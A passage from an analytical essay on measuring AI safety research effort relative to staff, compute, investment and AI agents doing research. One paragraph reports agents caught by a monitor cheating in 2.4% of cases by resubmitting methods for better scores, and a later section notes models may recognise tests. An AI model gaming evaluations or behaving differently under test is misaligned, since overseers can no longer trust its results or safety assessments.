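They then replaced compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. They did this because a researcher may have to test an idea at close to full size to know whether it works on the largest models, and full size keeps growing. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that people and experiments combine only in fixed proportions.

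They repeated both estimates on different data:

| Data | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict the companies' pay | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

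Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the last column, but 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it, and the estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, which is too large to rule out 1. The evidence that compute replaces researchers is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline number.

A more basic problem with the experiments estimate is that nobody publishes research compute for these companies over a decade. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which largely accounts for the close fit (98% of the variation).

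The ratio probably wasn't constant. In 2025 OpenAI's spending on research computing rose by more than half, while GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. The headcounts have a similar weakness because they cover all employees. They track the number of researchers only if researchers stayed the same fraction of the staff, but OpenAI hired many people to work on its products after ChatGPT. Most of the pay data outside DeepMind came from job advertisements and salary websites.

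For the safety trend, the raw-compute estimate implies that effort rose almost 15-fold and that technical safety staff fell 86% relative to effort. The experiments estimate implies growth closer to that of a headcount. If a developer's research compute grows 36-fold and its largest training run grows 25-fold, it can run only 1.4 times as many full-scale experiments. Staff grew 1.7-fold, so experiments are the slower-growing input, and even a headcount would overstate the growth in effort. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. They note that the raw-compute estimate has better data behind it, but that adding training compute should not have changed it if it was right.

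Theirs seems to be the only published estimate for AI laboratories. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites it, but assumes that research tasks can't easily replace one another, without estimating how far they can.

### AI agents as research labour

Every method so far treats L as a number of humans. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems had contributed no research labour before 2025, and excluded 2024 from one test in case they had. That assumption became untenable in 2026, at least at Anthropic.

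Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on the company's own research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figures use a six-level scale from Epoch AI, on which an AI system leads if it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, it does large chunks of the work under close direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's research work was at or above that lower level, and none was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

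Anthropic had about 5,300 employees a month later, so there were nearly six agents for every member of staff. How many researchers the agents are worth depends entirely on the conversion:

- By hours worked, agents that run all week put in 168 hours to a person's 40, so 30,000 of them equal 126,000 full-time staff.
- By cost, the answer is about 3,400. This uses $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a human researcher, from a study described below, and Anthropic's other agents may cost much more or less.
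- By time saved, the gain could be much smaller. If supervising a task takes a tenth of the time that doing it would, and Claude leads 26% of the work, the same staff get through about 1.3 times as much.

The last calculation leaves out time saved on work where Claude only assists, and its result is too high if much of the work Claude leads is work that nobody would have done by hand. The gap between 126,000 and a 30% gain for the existing staff is larger than the gap between any two denominators from 2022 to 2025, except chips. The problem is probably small for those earlier years, since Claude led almost none of the work even in February 2026.

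Agents also do safety research, so a headcount can miss effort in the numerator too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), groups of five Claude agents tried to train ten known faults out of small models, such as deceiving users or giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. Each agent spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, testing each one in about half an hour on one chip, and sharing results with the others. Across all the runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

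For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour, five agents running for the full 48 hours cost at most $960 in model use, which would pay one of the human researchers for less than a day. (The price leaves out the chips on which the agents trained the small models.)

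This doesn't mean that $960 buys more safety research than a person does in a day. The human researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 scores, some of which were due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the two results as directly comparable. The agents also needed benchmarks that people had built and checked, and a monitor caught them cheating in 2.4% of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score.

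An earlier Anthropic project gives a very different price. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked on an open-ended safety problem in April 2026 for more than 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. They closed 97% of the performance gap the project set out to close, while two people working for a week closed 23%. At $150 an hour, the two people would have cost $12,000. Converting by cost would count the agents' work as 1.5 times the human effort, although the agents closed about four times as much of the gap.

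If agents' work is counted in both safety research and total research, safety's share depends on how much of that work is on safety. Take a developer with 2,000 researchers, 100 of them on safety, and agents that do as much work as another 2,000. If 12% of the agents' work is on safety, safety's share of all research labour is 340 ÷ 4,000, or 8.5%. If none of it is, the share is 2.5%. The headcount share is 5% either way. Anthropic estimated that, in one week in July 2026, safety took 12% of its compute for AI-driven research and 6% of all its research compute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes these figures as conservative.

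In the long run, agents may help capabilities research more than alignment research. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can score, and they warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. A fault that appears only after days of unsupervised work takes many long runs to detect, so an agent can't try hundreds of fixes in an afternoon. If agents do help capabilities more, they will add more to the denominator than to the numerator, and a share based on headcount will overstate alignment's part of the research effort.

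Anthropic made all of these measurements itself. It built its index of Claude's work from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models for the ratings. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work is a risk. Other developers would have to publish the same figures before anyone could add them up for the whole field.

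The one attempt at an outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people with access to it can't yet say with confidence how much research labour the agents supply.

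## What the share is meant to show, and whether a share is needed

Better conversions can't settle which denominator is right, because people also disagree about what counts as AI effort. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that the US government require AI companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. If a company met both minimums exactly, its safety share would be 25% if all compute counts as AI effort, but 83% (25 ÷ 30) if only research compute counts.

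### Research or the whole industry

Counting only research has the advantage that the share doesn't change when a product becomes popular. Research fell from 74% to 51% of OpenAI's compute spending between 2024 and 2025. If safety had received a constant 6% of research compute, its share of all compute would have fallen from 4.4% to 3.1%, even with no change in OpenAI's research priorities.

The argument for including customers is that models can also do harm while people use them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a developer divides its compute and separates two kinds of danger. Training a stronger model is risky in itself, however fast the developer does it. A model in use adds risk every month, because it has repeated opportunities to act against its developer's intentions or to help someone misuse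 it. For people who worry mainly about the training risk, the relevant comparison is safety research with capability research. For those who worry about use, the number of customers matters too, since more use means more behaviour to monitor.

Companies can also move chips between uses. Gan assumes a developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers. Extra safety compute can come from either of the other two uses. Total compute is therefore the better denominator for judging how much a company could spare for safety, and research compute is better for judging how it divides its research.

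A public record of serious incidents, sorted by whether they happened during development or during customer use, would help decide whether the denominator should include customers' chips. If nearly all the incidents happened during training and internal testing, there would be little reason to include those chips.

### Does safety work need more chips?

Dividing safety staff by chips makes most sense if safety researchers need more chips whenever capability researchers get them. But a theorist who tries to prove that an AI system will accept correction needs little more than a laptop, and so does someone who drafts a licensing law. Interpretability researchers need to run models, but *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that they can improve their methods without using the largest ones, so universities can do this work. Evaluators testing what the newest model can do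 have to run that model, sometimes for days. Researchers who test new ways of training large models need the most compute.

Published research is mostly experimental. The same review found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024, including 31 on better ways to train models from human feedback and 19 on interpretability. Silva found that 94% of safety papers at ten conferences relied on automated metrics. Neither figure measures how many chips the experiments used. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than large training runs, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

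How much a chip shortage slows research depends on how people and compute combine, and estimates of how well one substitutes for the other in AI laboratories are too weak to settle that. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical developer that doubles the staff of every team and gives its capability researchers four times as much compute. In the table, the theorists' output depends on staff alone.

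| Team | Growth in compute | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| Capability researchers | 4-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Safety experimenters with the same growth in compute | 4-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Safety experimenters with no extra compute | none | 1.5-fold |
| Safety theorists | none needed | 2.0-fold |

Safety's share of the staff is the same in every row, yet the experimenters without extra chips fall 46% behind the capability researchers. The theorists fall 27% behind, though extra chips would not help them. A ratio of safety staff to compute would correctly show that theory was losing ground, but the remedy would be to hire theorists.

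Gan's model instead assumes that safety knowledge grows with safety's share of compute, not with the amount. If a developer's chips double in six months and safety keeps its 5%, the safety team has twice as many chips but learns no faster. Under the formula in the table, the same team would learn 37% faster. A developer has to keep the share constant if Gan's assumption is closer to the truth, but can let it fall as its chips multiply if the formula is.

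*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of AI research spending, the part spent on machines rather than people. If developers published it separately for safety and capability teams, outsiders could see whether safety researchers work with much less compute, but not whether they want more. A developer could find out by giving extra chips to some of its safety projects at random and comparing their results with those of the other projects.

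### Investment and expected profit

Investors pay for a share of future profits, so a company's valuation can rise without any change in its work. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times) reports that Anthropic recorded a $72.4 billion loss in the first half of 2026, mainly because a rise in its valuation made the notes it had issued, which investors can swap for shares, more valuable. The loss was eight times the company's $8.95 billion bill for compute and infrastructure, but none of it was spent on research.

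A higher valuation also increases the investment figures. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* puts Anthropic's estimated value at $965 billion in May 2026 and its target for the stock-market listing at more than $2 trillion. Selling 5% of the company would raise about $48 billion at the first valuation and more than $100 billion at the second. A safety ratio with that sale as its denominator would fall by about half, even if Anthropic had the same researchers and chips.

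But money that companies raise tends to fund research later, because investors help pay for computing that developers book in advance. A foundation that takes three years to train new safety researchers needs to know how big the AI industry will be when they finish. It may be able to estimate this earlier from investment than from a count of current staff.

An analyst could test this claim by comparing the money each developer raised in a given year with its research spending one, two and three years later. If the two moved together, investment would be a useful forecast of effort. But the series are still too short and the growth too fast for a convincing test. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per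 year*. Almost any series that grew quickly over those years would appear to predict that rise.

### Matching the denominator to the question

**Are researchers choosing safety?** This question calls for a count of people. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 68% wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to have a higher priority (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). In 2020, only 0.5% of the papers at Silva's ten conferences were about safety. The survey's 524 respondents were 17% of those contacted, and people who cared about governance may have been more likely to answer. Even so, many researchers seem to have supported safety work well before many of them did any. By 2025, 6.4% of the papers were about safety, which suggests that more researchers had started working on it.

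Counting authors would be a better way than counting papers to tell whether researchers are moving from capability research to safety, especially if the count followed the same people over time. Silva found that safety had overtaken AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. If a researcher on fair lending algorithms switches to alignment, the safety share rises even though nobody has left capability research. Private investment would be a useless denominator here, because a large funding round doesn't change anyone's research topic.

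**How do companies divide their research budgets?** The denominator here should be research spending or, if that isn't available, research compute. The best example is Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute for safety, which is probably an underestimate. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. If another 10% of its research compute went to such work, counting half of it as safety would raise the share from 6% to 11%.

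The figure also covers only 13 to 20 July 2026. If Anthropic had started a large training run on 21 July, the next week's safety share would have been lower without any change of policy. A share of compute omits salaries. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on researchers' pay and $3 billion on their compute, and safety gets 15% of the pay and 6% of the compute. Its safety budget is $150 million + $180 million = $330 million, or 8.3% of the total. This 8.3% is the figure to compare with the proposal that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic didn't disclose its safety spending in its draft prospectus, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the company.

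**Is testing keeping pace with the models companies build?** The simplest denominator here is the number of models. If a developer has 20 testers and releases 5 models one year, then has 24 testers and releases 12 models the next, its testing staff has grown 20%, but the time per model has halved, from four person-years to two. Testers as a share of total staff might not show this drop at all.

Counting models works well when each one goes through roughly the same tests. Longer tests need more compute per model, and a developer may then do better to divide its testing compute by its training compute. Minor updates complicate both measures, because an evaluator might reasonably test them less than an entirely new model. For example, Tom's Hardware describes two Anthropic models from September 2026, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which did similar tasks more cheaply than their predecessors. The draft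 prospectus calls for a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to keep Anthropic competitive, so the time available for each model could easily shrink. No developer seems to publish enough to calculate either ratio.

### The case for counting safety work alone

Any number of developers can use the same safety finding, whereas a chip can do only one job at a time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique. Other developers could then apply it to their own chatbots, and the inventors don't need to do ten times as much work if ten companies use it instead of one.

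Gan's model includes this reuse. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces every later risk by the same proportion:

risk with safety knowledge = risk without it × e^(−S)

When S is 0.5, the risk is 39% lower, whether the industry has one million chips or fifty million. On this view, a count of safety researchers or their results is more informative than any share. Whether the researchers publish also matters. If five companies each assign 20 people to the same problem and keep the work secret, the industry employs 100 researchers but may learn only as much as it would from 20.

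A similar argument comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where time and money do the most good. Its members often prefer neglected problems, where the easiest useful work is still undone. A common simplification is that each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of progress, so one more person adds progress in proportion to 1 ÷ N, where N is the number already working on the problem. By this estimate, when the number of technical safety researchers rose from 300 to 600, the value of the next one halved. The growth of capability research doesn't appear in this calculation. It could still make safety work more valuable by making AI more dangerous or leaving less time to make it safe, but that is a claim about the size of the problem and needs its own evidence.

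Neglect also varies by topic. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found no company papers on how several AI systems interact and only one on building small deceptive models to study them. It also judged that the companies had little incentive to do more work on either topic. A researcher choosing a topic would learn more from those two counts than from safety's share of the whole field.

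*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the stakes and does not use the size of the AI field. It points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year.

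The right amount also depends on how much the money would achieve. In Jones's model, spending is worthwhile only if this product is greater than 1:

effectiveness of spending × years of danger × value of the lives at stake, as a fraction of yearly GDP

With an effectiveness of 0.5, ten years of danger and a value of 60% of GDP, the product is 3, so some spending is justified. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones tried many combinations of such assumptions and found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most of them, even without counting future generations. DT Next gives the average as 8%.

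One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026). This is close to the $344.7 billion that private investors put into AI companies worldwide in 2025, but only by coincidence. If that investment fell by half, Jones's figure would stay the same unless the risk also changed.

Jones's figure is hard to turn into a research budget. At $1 million each, the 600 technical researchers on McAleese's 2025 list would cost $600 million a year, about a 500th of $310 billion. The field couldn't absorb that much quickly, and each extra dollar would achieve less. But the Covid figure mostly measures lost economic activity, not research grants, so a country might also give up some economic activity by delaying risky models. Jones gives a reason to think current spending is far too low, but leaves open how much of the increase should go to researchers.

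Gan's results add another reason to be careful when reading trends in shares, because safety's share of compute falls under the safest plan in his scenario. He assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Keeping safety at a constant 14.8% of compute reduces this to 57.7%. A plan that starts with more than a third of compute in safety and later cuts it to 5% reduces it to 51.0%, at the same total cost to customers. The second plan does better because early findings protect against more of the later danger.

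These probabilities come from assumed inputs and are not predictions. Safety work might also become more productive as researchers get better models to study. That could reverse the case for starting early, but only if productivity more than tripled over the period covered by Gan's model.

### When old findings stop working

The reply to the reuse argument is that new models fail in new ways. Anthropic warns in its draft prospectus that a model may recognise a test, which limits the company's ability to assess the model's safety, and that unexpected capabilities may become apparent only after release. A test that worked on last year's model could therefore falsely indicate that this year's is safe.

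Suppose a safety team produces 10 useful findings a year, and each new generation of models makes a quarter of the existing findings obsolete. With one generation a year, the stock of useful findings settles at 40. With two, it settles at about 23, although the team does as much work as before. The team would have to produce 17.5 findings a year to keep the stock at 40. The amount of safety work needed therefore depends on how quickly developers change their models, and less directly on how many chips or employees they have.

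The disagreement is partly about how fast findings go out of date. Researchers could measure this by applying the safety methods published in 2023, unchanged, to the models of each later year and recording how many still worked. If most did, the absolute amount of safety work would be the more useful figure. If most failed within a year or two, safety research would have to grow whenever development sped up.

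A share also shows what an institution chooses when it has more to spend. If a laboratory grows from 500 researchers to 2,000 and its safety team from 50 to 100, it does twice as much safety work. But it has given only 50 of its 1,500 new positions to safety, or 3.3%, down from the 10% it started with. A funder deciding whether to rely on that laboratory would want to know both facts. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's 20% pledge, which set a fixed amount of compute that would become a smaller share as the company's total grew.

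The share of the whole industry that works on safety is less informative about priorities, because it can fall when banks hire more machine-learning engineers, even if every leading developer has increased the share of its own staff who work on safety.

### What developers would have to publish

Most of these disputes need figures that only developers have. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a disclosure that would provide many of them. Each company would log how long every job ran, on which chips and for what purpose, convert the total to a common unit, and publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. Their invented example looks like this:

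| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the "other research" were about safety, its share would be 4% of total compute or 5.9% of research compute (4 ÷ 68). Adding the misuse monitors would bring the safety share to 8% of total compute. Readers could choose the denominator that suited their question if the company published the whole table and not just one percentage.

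The hard part is deciding what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to label doubtful work as capability, because they want to slow AI development and companies would otherwise relabel capability research as something else. That rule suits a limit on capability work but understates safety's share. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, so their breakdown would mostly leave out theory and policy. Companies would also have to disclose staff numbers by team, in full-time equivalents.

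The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions, which would avoid most of the classification. A company that used those chips for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The project suggests starting with a small minimum, such as 5%, and raising it if the rule produces useful safety work. It acknowledges that companies might keep their most advanced methods out of published experiments, which could make the research less relevant to the most important models.

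Outside auditors would also have to check the figures. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its compute allocation from inside the company. Dean and Larsen want auditors to examine a random sample of the projects that a company says are not capability research. They estimate that strong safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error could be larger than the entire 4% that goes to other research in their example.
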